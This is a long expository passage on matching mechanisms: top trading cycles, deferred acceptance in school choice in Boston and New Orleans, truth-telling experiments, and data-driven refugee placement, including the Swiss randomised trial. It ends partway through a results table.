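Ekici recently showed that Ma's result holds under a much weaker condition than Pareto efficiency. This condition, pair efficiency, requires only that no two traders would both gain by swapping the houses they end up with. In one of Ekici's examples, a market with seven traders has a single Pareto-efficient assignment but more than 128 pair-efficient ones. Top trading cycles is still the only pair-efficient mechanism that is strategy-proof and individually rational.

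The proof above fails at its last step, because three traders who each want the next one's house have no two-way swap to make. Ekici gets around this by shortening the loop. Suppose trader 1 reports h2, h3, h1. Strategy-proofness still rules out h2. If trader 1 got h3, trader 2 would be left with h2 and the two would want to swap, so pair efficiency rules out h3 as well. Trader 1 therefore keeps h1, and by strategy-proofness can't get h3 by ranking it first. But if trader 1 ranks h3 first, traders 1 and 3 want each other's houses while both keep their own, which pair efficiency forbids. Longer loops can be shortened in the same way, one trader at a time.

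Instead of efficiency, Ekici and Yenmez require that no two traders could ignore the mechanism and swap their original houses in a way that leaves one better off and the other no worse off. Together with individual rationality, this is the core's requirement applied only to groups of one or two. Top trading cycles is the only strategy-proof mechanism that meets both conditions, and it also meets the core's requirement for groups of every size. In marriage markets, the same three conditions single out deferred acceptance, provided that strategy-proofness applies only to the side that proposes. So the two procedures differ mainly in whether a pair acting on its own can swap houses or match with each other.

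In kidney exchange, surgeons usually operate on everyone in a loop at the same time, so long loops are hard to organise. But Ekici and Yenmez prove that any cap on loop length below the size of the market makes it impossible to meet all their conditions together. With shorter loops, either honesty is no longer always safe or some individuals or pairs could do better on their own.

These results assume that traders may have any strict ranking. *TTC Domains* (2025) extends Ma's theorem, and its version with pair efficiency, to narrower sets of rankings that meet a "top-two" condition. Klaus explains that this condition guarantees that traders can submit the reports the proof depends on, which rank the house they receive first and their own second. Uniqueness fails for many sets of rankings that don't meet the condition.

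Such limits also affect whether the conditions on pairs single out top trading cycles. Ekici and Yenmez (2026), in *Pair rationality and top trading cycles on single-peaked and single-dipped domains*, imagine houses in a line. With single-peaked rankings, each trader has a favourite spot and likes houses less the further they are from it in either direction. Other rules then satisfy their three conditions too. With single-dipped rankings, each trader has a least favourite spot and likes houses more the further they are from it, and top trading cycles is the only rule that satisfies the conditions, even without strategy-proofness.

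### Safe, but not obviously safe

Roth's proof takes some thought, and a trader who hasn't followed it may not trust the procedure. In 2017 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, for mechanisms that people play out step by step. Doi, Ikeda and Nakamura (2026), in *Obvious Group Manipulations and Top Trading Cycles*, describe it as comparing a pessimistic view of honesty with an optimistic view of lying. Whenever a person has to choose, the worst outcome that could follow from honesty must be at least as good as the best that could follow from a lie.

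Honesty is safe under serial dictatorship if people choose in turn from the houses that remain. Anyone who chooses honestly gets their favourite of those houses, so no other choice could give them anything better.

Top trading cycles is generally not obviously strategy-proof, because the best possible result of a lie can beat the worst possible result of honesty. Suppose three traders each like their own house least, and trader 1, who owns h1 and prefers h2 to h3, has to answer first. If trader 1 honestly asks for h2, the other two may swap with each other and leave trader 1 with h1. If trader 1 falsely asks for h3, trader 3 may turn out to want h1, and trader 1 would get h3, which is better than h1. The same problem arises whichever trader answers first.

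The danger is an illusion, because the two outcomes depend on different behaviour by trader 3. If trader 3 wants h1, they will keep pointing to trader 1, so trader 1 can ask for h2 first and still get h3 later. But seeing this requires the argument about chains from Roth's proof, and Li's standard is meant for people who don't reason that far. The next section describes experiments that test whether people tell the truth in practice.

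With only two traders, the problem disappears. If trader 1 offers to swap, the worst outcome is that trader 2 refuses and trader 1 keeps h1, which trader 1 would also keep by not offering. Peter Troyan showed in 2019 that when places have local priorities, top trading cycles has an obviously strategy-proof version only if no three people each rank above the other two on some place's list. In effect, no more than two people may control the remaining places at any one time. A housing market with three or more owners always breaks this condition. Doi and colleagues report that an obviously strategy-proof version also exists when people's rankings of places are single-dipped.

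In 2020, Troyan and Thayer Morrill asked instead which lies are easy to spot. They call a lie obvious if it improves either the best or the worst outcome a person could face. Doi and colleagues find that this test is very easy to pass in housing markets, since every individually rational and pair-efficient mechanism is free of obvious lies, including the one under which trader 3 gained by refusing h1. Trader 3's best and worst possible outcomes are the same with or without the lie, so spotting it takes some knowledge of what the others want. But when Doi and colleagues extend the test to groups, top trading cycles is again the only individually rational and pair-efficient mechanism that passes.

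### What ties change

Honesty is still safe for individual traders who are indifferent between some houses, provided the organiser fixes the tie-breaking rule in advance. The rule turns a trader's honest report with ties into a strict ranking, and Roth's theorem applies to that ranking. Lying cannot get the trader a house ranked higher than the one an honest report would get, so it cannot get them a house they really prefer.

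When preferences can include ties, the mechanism no longer protects against manipulation by groups. In the earlier market, A likes b and c equally, and the tie-breaking rule makes A and B swap although C wants b. A could help C by claiming to prefer c. C would then get b, and neither A nor B would be worse off. The lie here would also correct the inefficiency that the tie-breaking rule caused.

Sandholtz and Tai (2025) report in *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences* that Lars Ehlers proved in 2002 that, once traders may have any ties, no mechanism for these markets is both Pareto-efficient and safe from groups who lie together. But more elaborate versions of trading cycles, published in 2011 and 2012, are strategy-proof, which means that no individual can gain by lying. They are also Pareto-efficient and select from the core when it isn't empty.

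Gale's procedure also resists manipulation by groups when people are indifferent only between identical houses. Sandholtz and Tai prove that fixed tie-breaking guarantees a Pareto-efficient result only where everyone agrees on which houses are identical. Their example of a harder case is a San Francisco school where about a quarter of the places are for Cantonese immersion. A family whose children already speak Cantonese may not mind which kind of place they get, while another family cares a great deal. Towns raise the same difficulty, because a family that knows nothing about two towns may rank them equally, while another prefers the one where it has cousins.

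### People who arrive with nothing

Ma's theorem also assumes that every participant owns something, but university housing offices deal with both existing tenants and newcomers, who have no room yet. Sönmez and Ünver describe a common arrangement in which tenants either keep their room or give it up and enter a lottery for the picking order. Some tenants who would like to move stay where they are because they could end up with a worse room.

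In 1999, Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed a remedy called "You request my house – I get your turn". People choose in a fixed order until someone asks for the room of a tenant who hasn't yet chosen. That tenant then moves just ahead of the person asking. If tenants' requests form a loop, those tenants trade rooms and leave. Tenants can therefore enter without risk, and the mechanism is strategy-proof, Pareto-efficient and individually rational.

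The outcome is no longer unique, however, because it can depend on the picking order, which the organiser has to choose. If everyone is a tenant, the order makes no difference and the outcome is the same as under Gale's procedure. If everyone is a newcomer, as refugee families are, there is nothing to trade and the mechanism is serial dictatorship.

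## School places: trading cycles against deferred acceptance

Pupils applying to a new school have no places to trade either, but a district can't let them choose one at a time in a single order. State and local laws may require a school to favour children who live nearby, have a sibling there, or need its bilingual programme. The same child can therefore rank near the top at one school and near the bottom at another.

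*School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) proposed two mechanisms that take account of such local priorities: deferred acceptance (DA) and a new version of top trading cycles (TTC) in which pupils trade their priorities.

They wanted to replace systems like Boston's. Boston offered each school's seats to the pupils who had ranked it first, then any remaining seats to those who had ranked it second, and so on. This kind of rule let Ben gain by lying in the three-town example. About 45 per cent of the Boston pupils who got their third choice or worse would have benefited from removing an oversubscribed school from the top of their list, according to Boston Public Schools' *Recommendation to Implement A New BPS Assignment Algorithm* (2005), a presentation to the city's school committee.

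### Turning priorities into something to trade

Under deferred acceptance, a pupil who ranks high on a school's list has a claim to a seat there ahead of pupils who rank lower. Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez suggested a milder interpretation, in which a high rank gives the pupil a better opportunity to get in. The pupil can use that opportunity or trade it for a seat they prefer.

Their procedure runs as follows:

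1. Every pupil points to their favourite school among those with free seats.
2. Every school with free seats points to the pupil who is highest on its list among those still without a place.
3. Wherever the pointers form a closed loop, each pupil in the loop gets a seat at the school they are pointing to and leaves. A counter for each school in the loop falls by one, and a school whose counter reaches zero leaves too.
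4. The remaining pupils and schools start again from step 1.

A loop always exists, for the same reason as in Gale's procedure. The shortest possible loop is a pupil and a school that point to each other, so the pupil takes the seat without trading.

Being first on a school's list works much like owning a house. The school keeps pointing to that pupil until the pupil is placed, so they can always have a seat there if they find nothing better. If the school has 50 seats, the first 50 pupils on its list have this guarantee. The school can give away a seat only in a loop that also places the pupil it is pointing to, so it can't fill up before the first 50 have been placed there or elsewhere.

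Ownership also passes down a school's list. When the first pupil on the list leaves for a different school, the school that listed them points to the next pupil, who can then trade a place there. In the housing market, by contrast, a house always leaves with its owner.

The mechanism is Pareto-efficient, and it is strategy-proof for much the same reason as Gale's original. If all schools have the same list, it becomes serial dictatorship in the order of that list. "You request my house – I get your turn" is a special case in which every room has the same list, except that the room's current tenant comes first.

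### Three students and three schools

The standard example of how the two mechanisms differ goes back to a 1982 paper by Roth. It has three students and three schools with one seat each. The earlier example with three towns was the same problem with different names. Students i1, i2 and i3 were Ada, Ben and Cleo, and schools s1, s2 and s3 were Hill, Lake and Port.

| Student | Ranking | Seat under DA | Seat under TTC |
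|---|---|---|---|
| i1 | s2, s1, s3 | s1 | s2 |
| i2 | s1, s2, s3 | s2 | s1 |
| i3 | s1, s2, s3 | s3 | s3 |

The local priorities are i1, i3, i2 at s1 and i2, i1, i3 at s2. The list at s3 makes no difference here.

Under deferred acceptance, as in the earlier run, i3 gains nothing by applying to s1, but the application sets off a chain of rejections that leaves i1 and i2 with their second choices.

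In round one of TTC, i1 points to s2, s2 points to i2, i2 points to s1, and s1 points back to i1. This completes a cycle, so i1 and i2 both get their first choices. Student i3 also points to s1, but no school points to i3. Only i3 and s3 remain in round two.

Two students prefer the TTC result and the third gets the same seat either way, but under TTC i3 has justified envy of i2 at s1. Student i3 has no justified envy of i1 at s2, because s2 ranks i1 above i3.

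### Why no mechanism can have both

This example shows that no mechanism can always be both stable and Pareto-efficient. In a stable assignment i1 must get s1 or s2, because i1 is first on s1's list and could object to getting anything worse. By the same reasoning i2 must also get s1 or s2, so i3 gets s3. If i1 and i2 each had their first choice, i3 could object to i2's seat at s1. The only stable assignment therefore gives i1 and i2 each other's favourite school, which is inefficient.

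Still, Gale and Shapley proved that every student likes DA's result at least as much as any other stable assignment. In 2002, Haluk Ergin identified which sets of local priorities never produce a conflict between stability and efficiency. The obvious case is when all the schools share a single list.

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez left the choice between the mechanisms to policymakers, but suggested that it should depend on where the priorities come from. In Turkey, a central examination sets the priorities for university places and the law forbids justified envy, so DA is the natural choice. In Columbus, Ohio, some schools guaranteed seats to local pupils, and a lottery ranked everybody else. Under TTC, local pupils could keep their guaranteed seats or trade them for better ones, and any justified envy would come from the lottery, which is a weaker reason to block an exchange than an examination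 result.

They also argued for DA where neighbouring districts might later merge their systems. If each school still ranks its own district's pupils above outsiders, the old assignments remain stable in the merged system, so DA gives every pupil a seat at least as good as before. A merger under TTC can leave some pupils worse off.

### How much justified envy TTC allows

Like TTC, serial dictatorship is efficient and strategy-proof, and it is much simpler. The case for TTC therefore has to be that it makes better use of the local priorities.

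Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency, Justified Envy, and Incentives in Priority-Based Matching*, made this claim precise. They define one mechanism as having less justified envy than another if, for all preferences and priorities, every student who has justified envy at a school under the first also has it at that school under the second. A mechanism that removed a hundred cases of justified envy but created one new case would not have less justified envy by this definition.

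Their main theorem assumes that each school has one seat and a list without ties. Under these conditions, no Pareto-efficient and strategy-proof mechanism has strictly less justified envy than TTC.

A small change to the example shows why strategy-proofness matters here. Suppose i1 now ranks the schools s2, s3, s1. TTC gives the same result as before, and i3 still has justified envy at s1. But DA now gives s3 to i1, s2 to i2 and s1 to i3, which is both stable and efficient. A mechanism that used DA whenever its result was efficient, and TTC otherwise, would not be strategy-proof. If i1 went back to reporting s2, s1, s3, DA's result would be inefficient, the mechanism would switch to TTC, and i1 would get s2 instead of s3. *Minimizing Justified Envy in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, uses a very similar example.

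The proof follows that of Ma's theorem, but uses the condition on justified envy instead of individual rationality. A student who does not get the school they point to in a TTC cycle now reports that school first and the school that points to them second. If they got anything worse than their reported second choice, they would have justified envy at a school where they outrank every remaining student, and they have no such envy under TTC. Ma's theorem follows when each owner ranks first for their own house and everyone else ties for second.

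The theorem rules out this property for any version of TTC that replaces the true lists with altered ones, including serial dictatorship, where every school uses the same list. It doesn't rule it out for other mechanisms.

### Schools with more than one seat

The theorem fails when schools have multiple seats, as real schools do. Suppose s1 has two seats and s2 has one. Students i1 and i3 prefer s2, and i2 prefers s1. The priority order is i1, i2, i3 at s1 and i2, i3, i1 at s2.

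In round one i1 and i2 trade, so i1 gets s2 and i2 gets s1. Student i3 takes the other seat at s1 and has justified envy, because s2 ranks i3 above i1. But i2 did not need to trade, because s1 has two seats and ranks i2 second. If i2 had taken one of those seats without trading, s2 would have pointed to i3 next, i3 would have taken its only seat, and i1 would have gone to s1. DA produces this outcome, which is efficient and leaves nobody with justified envy. The TTC outcome is also efficient, but i3 does worse under TTC than under DA.

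Two variants of TTC try to avoid such unnecessary trades. In Thayer Morrill's variant, pupils whose favourite school already guarantees them a seat take it before any trading starts. Hakimov and Kesten's variant gives each guaranteed seat to a separate pupil, so that more pupils can trade at once. Both avoid the problem in this example, but Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues showed in the 2017 version that neither minimises justified envy in general. A mechanism that does so must exist, but nobody had found a practical way to construct it.

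If local priorities are random, top trading cycles (TTC) produces less justified envy on average than serial dictatorship with a random picking order. A pupil who gets a seat without trading causes no justified envy, because everyone still waiting has lower priority at that school. Longer cycles create as much justified envy as a lottery would. The advantage of TTC therefore depends on how many pupils get their seats without trading, and it can disappear in very large markets where each school has only a few seats.

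### What the choice would have meant in two cities

The 2020 study also ran the mechanisms on real applications from New Orleans and Boston, using the districts' actual priorities. It broke ties with 100 sets of lottery numbers. The figures are averages per entry grade, with 1,196 applicants in New Orleans and 1,893 in Boston. An "instance" is one student's justified envy of one other student's seat.

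| City and mechanism | First choice | No seat | Students with justified envy | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, TTC | 772 | 222 | 158 | 1,111 |
| New Orleans, serial dictatorship | 777 | 228 | 213 | 6,546 |
| New Orleans, DA | 762 | 217 | 0 | 0 |
| Boston, TTC | 1,240 | 102 | 129 | 768 |
| Boston, serial dictatorship | 1,236 | 124 | 280 | 3,650 |
| Boston, DA | 1,227 | 96 | 0 | 0 |

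TTC respects priorities better than serial dictatorship does. In New Orleans it produces about a sixth as many instances of justified envy, and almost as many pupils get their first choice. The variants by Morrill and by Hakimov and Kesten give nearly the same results as standard TTC, so the theoretical problem with unnecessary trades hardly matters in these two cities.

TTC compares less favourably with DA. It gives 10 more pupils their first choice in New Orleans and 13 more in Boston, which is less than one per cent of applicants in either city. But under TTC, 158 pupils in New Orleans and 129 in Boston have justified envy. TTC also leaves slightly more pupils without a seat, so some pupils must do worse than they would under DA.

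The gap is larger in New York, where more than 80,000 pupils a year apply to over 750 high school programmes. There, the two mechanisms differ noticeably in the share of pupils who get their higher choices. A district therefore needs to simulate both on its own data to tell how much efficiency it would lose under DA.

### One year of TTC in New Orleans

New Orleans is the only place known to have used TTC for school admissions. The state-run Recovery School District had taken over most of the city's schools after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. By the 2011–12 school year it had 73 schools, including 60 charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Families had applied to schools separately until the district introduced OneApp, a single application on which they could rank up to eight schools.

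Officials gave priority to siblings, to children from schools that were closing and to those who lived nearby. They discussed the trade-off between efficiency and avoiding justified envy, and chose TTC because they wanted "as many students as possible to get into their top choice school". They worried about how to explain the mechanism, so they trained staff in the basics and released publicity material before the first run.

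*New Orleans school choice goes live* (2012), a post on Roth's blog, reproduces a newspaper report of the results. The district placed more than 25,000 applicants in 67 schools. Among the 3,841 who wanted a kindergarten or ninth-grade seat, 76 per cent got their first choice and 84 per cent got one of their top three. The district called the system a success, although the later simulations suggest DA would have produced similar figures.

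After one year, the district switched to DA. The 2017 version of the study gives three reasons. First, the district wanted to bring in more schools, including some that auditioned applicants for music, arts or sports programmes. Such schools have preferences and might try to admit a pupil they liked better, so stability mattered for practical reasons as well as for fairness. Second, staff found it hard to tell parents why another child had got a seat instead of theirs. Under DA they could reply that everyone who got in had a higher priority. Third, OneApp began to handle places at private schools under a state voucher programme, and Louisiana's education department thought that justified envy might be open to legal challenge under the law that had expanded the programme.

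Roth, who helped design the system, recalls the change a little differently in *Top trading cycles (and recollections of New Orleans), in AER:Insights* (2020). He writes that the designers had to switch to deferred acceptance after the district grew and developed more complex requirements for expressing priorities.

The disappointed parent can get an answer under TTC too, but it is more complicated. Jacob Leshno and Irene Lo later showed that cutoffs can describe TTC's results. DA has one cutoff per school, and a pupil who clears it can have a seat there. TTC has a cutoff for every pair of schools, because a pupil can get into one school by ranking high enough at another. For the 46 schools in the New Orleans simulation, that could mean 2,116 cutoffs instead of 46.

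San Francisco almost became a second district to use TTC. Its school board approved a TTC system in March 2010, but staff apparently never implemented it, and the district declined to publish the algorithm it used instead.

### Why Boston preferred deferred acceptance

Boston seriously considered TTC before rejecting it. A task force recommended it in 2004 after a series of community forums, arguing that DA "cuts down on the amount of choice afforded to families". The task force thought TTC took account of priorities while leaving more room for choice.

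*The Boston Public School Match*, by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, reports that the school committee asked a team of economists how to decide. The economists asked in return whether anyone would mind if two students, who each preferred the school in the other's neighbourhood, traded priorities and went to those schools. They suggested that somebody might object because the district would have to pay for transport, because the neighbourhood might benefit when parents walk their children to school, or because the parents of a third child might sue if a pupil with lower priority got in ahead of theirs.

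The district's 2005 presentation illustrated the trade with two students, Estella and Frank. Estella wants to go to the Murphy school but has priority at the Channing, where she has a sibling. Frank has priority at the Murphy and wants the Channing. Under TTC they swap, and both get their first choice. But the district gives siblings priority to keep families together, and this swap uses Estella's sibling priority to admit Frank to the Channing while she goes to a different school from her sibling.

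Boston Public Schools recommended DA and gave three objections to TTC. First, it argued that trading shifted attention to the priorities and away from the goals behind them. It had made the same point in terms of ownership on an earlier slide of its presentation, where it warned that trading could dilute the effect of priorities if they belonged to the district and not to parents. Second, it argued that families might list a school they didn't want, in the hope of trading it. Third, it thought that trading behind the scenes would make the process less transparent.

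Under TTC, a school points to the highest pupil on its list whether or not that pupil has ranked it, so Estella can trade her priority at the Channing without listing the school. But the district worried that families would mistakenly believe they had to list unwanted schools to trade their priority there, and a family that believes this may well submit a false ranking.

The objection about goals is more serious, and it applies to towns as well. If Hill puts Ada first because she has a cousin there, it may not want her to pass that priority to Ben. A trade is easier to defend when the priority only serves to ration scarce places, since it then matters little which of the two families uses it.

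In simulations using applications from 2001–02, the old system, DA and TTC each gave at least 74 per cent of pupils their first choice in all three grades the economists examined, so the committee had little reason to choose TTC for its results. It chose DA in 2005, two years after New York did.

Sönmez and Ünver also mention the risk that families with justified envy will sue. A district that uses DA can show a court that it followed its own priority lists, while one that uses TTC has to defend the idea that priorities can be traded, which it may never have stated in its rules.

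### Do people tell the truth?

Both mechanisms are strategy-proof, but their guarantees hold only if people report their preferences honestly. Researchers can't easily tell from real applications whether families do, because they don't know what the families want. In a laboratory, they can set each participant's true ranking by paying a different amount for each school. They usually count a participant as truthful only if the submitted list matches that ranking exactly.

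Truth-telling under TTC varies widely between experiments. *Pick-an-object Mechanisms* (2020), by Bó and Hakimov, cites these rates:

| Experiment | Truthful reports under TTC |
|---|---|
| Hakimov and Kesten | 41% |
| Chen and Sönmez (2006) | 46% |
| Calsamiglia and colleagues (2010) | 62% |
| Pais and Pintér (2008) | 85% |

Yan Chen and Sönmez also tested DA. More participants told the truth under DA than under TTC, and DA produced more efficient assignments, although in theory TTC is the more efficient of the two. TTC is efficient for the rankings that people submit, so if half of those are false, the result may be inefficient for the true ones.

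DA doesn't reliably produce honesty either. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) notes that experiments have found widespread misreporting even under strategy-proof mechanisms. A 2024 experiment found more truth-telling under a modified DA that recovers some of the lost efficiency, even though this version, unlike DA, can reward lying. Participants evidently respond to something other than the formal guarantee that lying won't help them.

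The way people make their choices may affect whether they choose truthfully. Bó and Hakimov compared ordinary TTC, where participants submit a complete ranking, with a version in which they pick one object at a time from those still available and choose again only if that object is no longer on offer. Both versions use the same rule for assigning objects, in a setting where TTC has no obviously strategy-proof version. Truthful behaviour was 20 percentage points more common when participants picked one object at a time.

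This fits the explanation in the previous section, since people who pick step by step can see that they get another choice if they don't get their first. However, the organiser has to contact people repeatedly, which would be harder with refugee families waiting abroad than with students in a laboratory. Serial dictatorship has less need for step-by-step choice. Bó and Hakimov found relatively little manipulation under it even when participants submitted complete rankings, and attributed this to the rule's simplicity.

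Protecting students against a bad outcome can also encourage them to rank schools honestly. *School Choice with Appeals* (2026) reports an experiment at the University of Essex with 1,022 participants, in which groups of seven students competed for places at three schools. Some played under DA and others under immediate acceptance, the rule that Boston had abandoned. In some treatments, students could appeal after an unjustified rejection. Under immediate acceptance, appeals raised truth-telling by about 11 percentage points, because they made it less risky to rank an ambitious school first. The effect under DA was clearly different, as expected, since DA makes no unjustified rejections.

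The experiment didn't include TTC, where appeals of this kind would cause a problem. In the three-student example, i3 could appeal against losing s1 to i2, because i3 ranks above i2 on s1's list. If i3 won the appeal, i2 would lose the seat, which would undo the trade that made i1 and i2 better off.

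## Placement by predicted employment in the United States and Switzerland

Some governments and agencies have tried computer systems for placing refugees that, unlike school assignment, do not need families to rank their options. The systems use records of past arrivals to estimate where each new family is most likely to find work, then look for the assignment with the highest predicted employment. This approach, called outcome-based placement, makes sense only if a family's first town affects its later life.

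### Evidence that the first town matters

Comparing refugees who live in different towns can't establish how a town affects their earnings, because people choose where to live. *Ethnic Enclaves and the Economic Success of Immigrants* (Edin, Fredriksson and Åslund, 2003) found strong signs of such sorting in Sweden. *Ethnic Enclaves and Immigrant Labor Market Outcomes* (Damm, 2009) found that refugees in Denmark with disadvantages that don't appear in the data tended to move to areas with many compatriots. Low earnings in those areas may therefore reflect the disadvantages of the people who moved there.

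Government placement can avoid this problem. Between 1987 and 1991, the Swedish government chose the first municipality of about 90 per cent of refugees. It had planned to use places with good prospects for work or study, but officials, who never met the refugees, sent them wherever housing was available. Some municipalities tried to pick better-educated refugees, so placement was not completely random, but it was close to random among refugees with the same recorded characteristics.

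Åslund and Rooth (2003), in *Do when and where matter?*, followed 46,967 working-age refugees who received residence permits in those years. They looked at local unemployment two years after the permit, when most refugees had finished their introductory courses. Each extra percentage point of unemployment lowered a refugee's earnings by 13 to 17 per cent and the chance of having a job by at least 3 percentage points. The effect on earnings was still there ten years after the permit, even though refugees were free to leave. A one-point gap was not unusual, as it roughly separated the median refugee's area from the worst tenth.

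In Denmark, Azlor, Damm and Schultz-Nielsen also found, in *Local Labour Demand and Immigrant Employment* (2020), that refugees sent to a municipality with an employment rate one percentage point higher were 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points more likely to have a job two to four years later. Damm estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in the size of the local ethnic community raised annual earnings by 18 per cent, for skilled and unskilled refugees alike. This finding is a problem for governments that disperse refugees to integrate them, and Damm and Rosholm argue that dispersal can itself hold back integration.

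Placement also affects children. In *Peers, neighborhoods and immigrant student achievement*, Åslund, Edin and colleagues (2010) found that pupils in Sweden got better grades if the government had placed their family near more highly educated adults of the same ethnicity. The effect was small, at 0.9 percentile ranks per standard deviation.

These studies show that some places are better than others for the average refugee. They don't show that a government could raise total employment by rearranging refugees among towns with fixed capacities. Suppose family f's chance of finding work in town t is

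p(f, t) = a_f + b_t,

where a_f depends only on the family and b_t only on the town. If every place is filled, the total is the sum of all the a's and all the b's, whoever goes where. A family that moves to a better town simply takes the place of another that would have gained just as much. Rearrangement helps only if some families benefit more than others from a particular town.

### From past records to an assignment

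There is some evidence of such differences. In Switzerland, for example, French-speaking refugees from Africa gained more from their French in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones. This example comes from a 2018 study by Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, which set out the method that later systems have followed. It has three stages:

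1. Modelling. For each town, the researchers fit a statistical model to the records of refugees who went there in the past. The model relates employment to characteristics such as age, education, language and country of origin. Applying all the models to a new arrival gives an estimated chance of employment in every town.
2. Mapping. Families travel together, so the individual estimates have to become one figure per family. The researchers preferred the chance that at least one member finds work. If a_ij is person i's chance in town j, this is 1 − ∏(1 − a_ij), with the product taken over the family's members. Two adults with chances of 30 and 40 per cent have a joint figure of 1 − 0.7 × 0.6, or 58 per cent. The formula assumes that one adult's success doesn't affect the other's.
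3. Matching. An optimisation program finds the assignment with the highest average family figure, subject to each town's capacity and any other restrictions.

Suppose the first two stages gave the following chances of work for the three people in the earlier example:

| | Hill | Lake | Port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Ben | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Cleo | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Of the six possible assignments, the one with the highest expected number of jobs, 1.3, puts Ada in Hill, Ben in Lake and Cleo in Port. Ben would have a better chance of a job in Hill, but sending him there would lower the others' combined chances by more than it raised his. Pareto efficiency never requires weighing one person's gain against other people's losses. Outcome-based placement can do so because it measures everyone's result in the same unit, the probability of a job.

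Bansak and colleagues tried the method on historical data from both countries. The American records came from one of the largest resettlement agencies.

| | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age refugees in the data | 33,782, arriving 2011–16 | 22,159, arriving 1999–2013 |
| Test group | 919, arriving in the third quarter of 2016 | 888, arriving in 2013 |
| Measure of success | In work 90 days after arrival | In work at the end of the third calendar year |
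| Employment under the actual placement | 34% | 15% |
| Predicted employment under the method | 48% | 26% |

The test groups included only refugees who could have gone anywhere, and each place was assigned as many cases as it had actually received. The predicted gains in employment were about 41 per cent in the United States and 73 per cent in Switzerland.

The American measure covers only the first 90 days because, as *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020) explains, it is the only outcome agencies have to report. Early employment tends to last. In the Swiss data, refugees with a job at the end of their first calendar year were 43 percentage points more likely to have one at the end of their third. But a 90-day measure misses the benefit of a language course that leads to a better job in the second year.

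### Leaving room for later arrivals

The American agency HIAS adopted the approach in 2017, according to *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). It used software called Annie MOORE, short for Matching and Outcome Optimization for Refugee Empowerment. HIAS had to place families in weekly batches, without knowing who would arrive later in the year. The first version of the software used what computer scientists call a greedy rule, which found the best assignment for each batch and ignored the rest of the year.

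A greedy rule fills the most promising towns too early. Suppose Ben arrives first, then Ada, then Cleo. Ben goes to Hill, his best town. Ada goes to Port, her best remaining option, and Cleo gets Lake. The expected total is 1.2 jobs instead of 1.3.

Ahani and colleagues corrected this by charging each placement for the opportunities it takes from later families. When Ben arrives, giving away the place in Hill would reduce the best total for Ada and Cleo from 80 percentage points to 60, so Hill carries a charge of 20. Giving away Lake or Port would cost them nothing. After the charge, Hill is worth 40 to Ben and Lake is worth 50, so he goes to Lake and leaves Hill for Ada. In general, a family i of s_i people goes to the town ℓ with the highest value of

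u_iℓ − s_i p_ℓ,

where u_iℓ is the number of family members whom the model expects to find work there and p_ℓ is the charge per place. The charges work rather like the token prices in Gale's housing market, which kept trader 4 from buying h1.

The real software has no advance information about Ada and Cleo, so it estimates the charges by simulating many sequences of future arrivals, drawn from the families who came in the previous six months. It also has to keep families together and avoid sending them to towns that lack a service they need, such as a translator or support for single parents.

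On HIAS data from 2014 to 2019, this method achieved over 98 per cent of the employment possible with perfect knowledge of the year's arrivals, while the greedy rule typically achieved about 90 per cent. HIAS then added the new method to Annie MOORE. These percentages measure how well each method deals with uncertainty about arrivals, assuming the employment predictions are correct. If the predictions were poor, 98 per cent of the predicted maximum might mean few extra jobs.

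### Predicted gains under scrutiny

The estimates in the 2018 study have a related weakness, because the researchers used the same models to choose the assignment and to evaluate it. Some predictions are too high by chance, perhaps because a town has few past refugees of a certain kind. An optimisation program tends to pick those towns, and the evaluation then counts the errors as extra jobs, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

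Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested how bad the problem could be by simulating refugees and 43 towns that resembled the American data. They made each person's chance of work the average of a personal score and a town score, so no rearrangement could raise total employment, as the formula above shows. They still found an apparent gain of around 60 per cent when they applied the 2018 method and its usual evaluation. Evaluating the assignment with models trained on resampled data, as Annie MOORE's developers had done, did not reliably remove the bias.

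This means that an estimate of this kind could look just as impressive even if the real placements didn't help. As Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the placements fail to help.

A safer evaluation uses only the actual outcomes of refugees whom the agency happened to send to the town the method would have chosen, and gives more weight to those who were less likely to be sent there. With dozens of towns, few refugees qualify, so the results are imprecise. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to the original American assignments in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The weighted outcomes gave a gain of 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8, compared with the 13.2 points the models had predicted. Two methods that combined weighting with predictions gave 9.6 and 10.8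 points, and only the second had an interval that excluded zero.

Merging the smallest towns made the estimates larger and moved all the intervals above zero. With newer models and all the agency's 2016 arrivals, one set of estimates ranged from 4.3 to 8.6 points. The winner's curse therefore probably doesn't explain the whole American gain, but the intervals are wide enough that the true gain could be small.

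### The Swiss trial

Only an experiment could show what happens when officials follow the recommendations. In May 2018 the Immigration Policy Lab (2018), a research group at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, announced a test with the Swiss government. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026) published the results in September 2026 in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*. They believe theirs is the first randomised trial of the method.

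The trial covered people who had entered as asylum seekers, received protection and could go to any of the 26 cantons. From January 2020 to June 2023, a computer assigned each case at random to one of two groups. In the first group, the placement officer saw the canton the algorithm had chosen to maximise employment, while in the second the officer saw one drawn at random under the usual quotas. Neither officers nor refugees knew which group a case was in. Officers could overrule the recommendation but followed it about 97 per cent of the time.

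The groups had separate, identical quotas for cantons and nationalities, so the algorithm couldn't do better by sending more people to Zurich, or more Afghans to a canton where Afghans did well. Any gain had to come from a better choice of which individuals went where, and the Swedish and Danish studies leave open whether such a choice helps.

The main analysis covers 2,000 cases, most of them single adults:

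| Outcome | Usual placement | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
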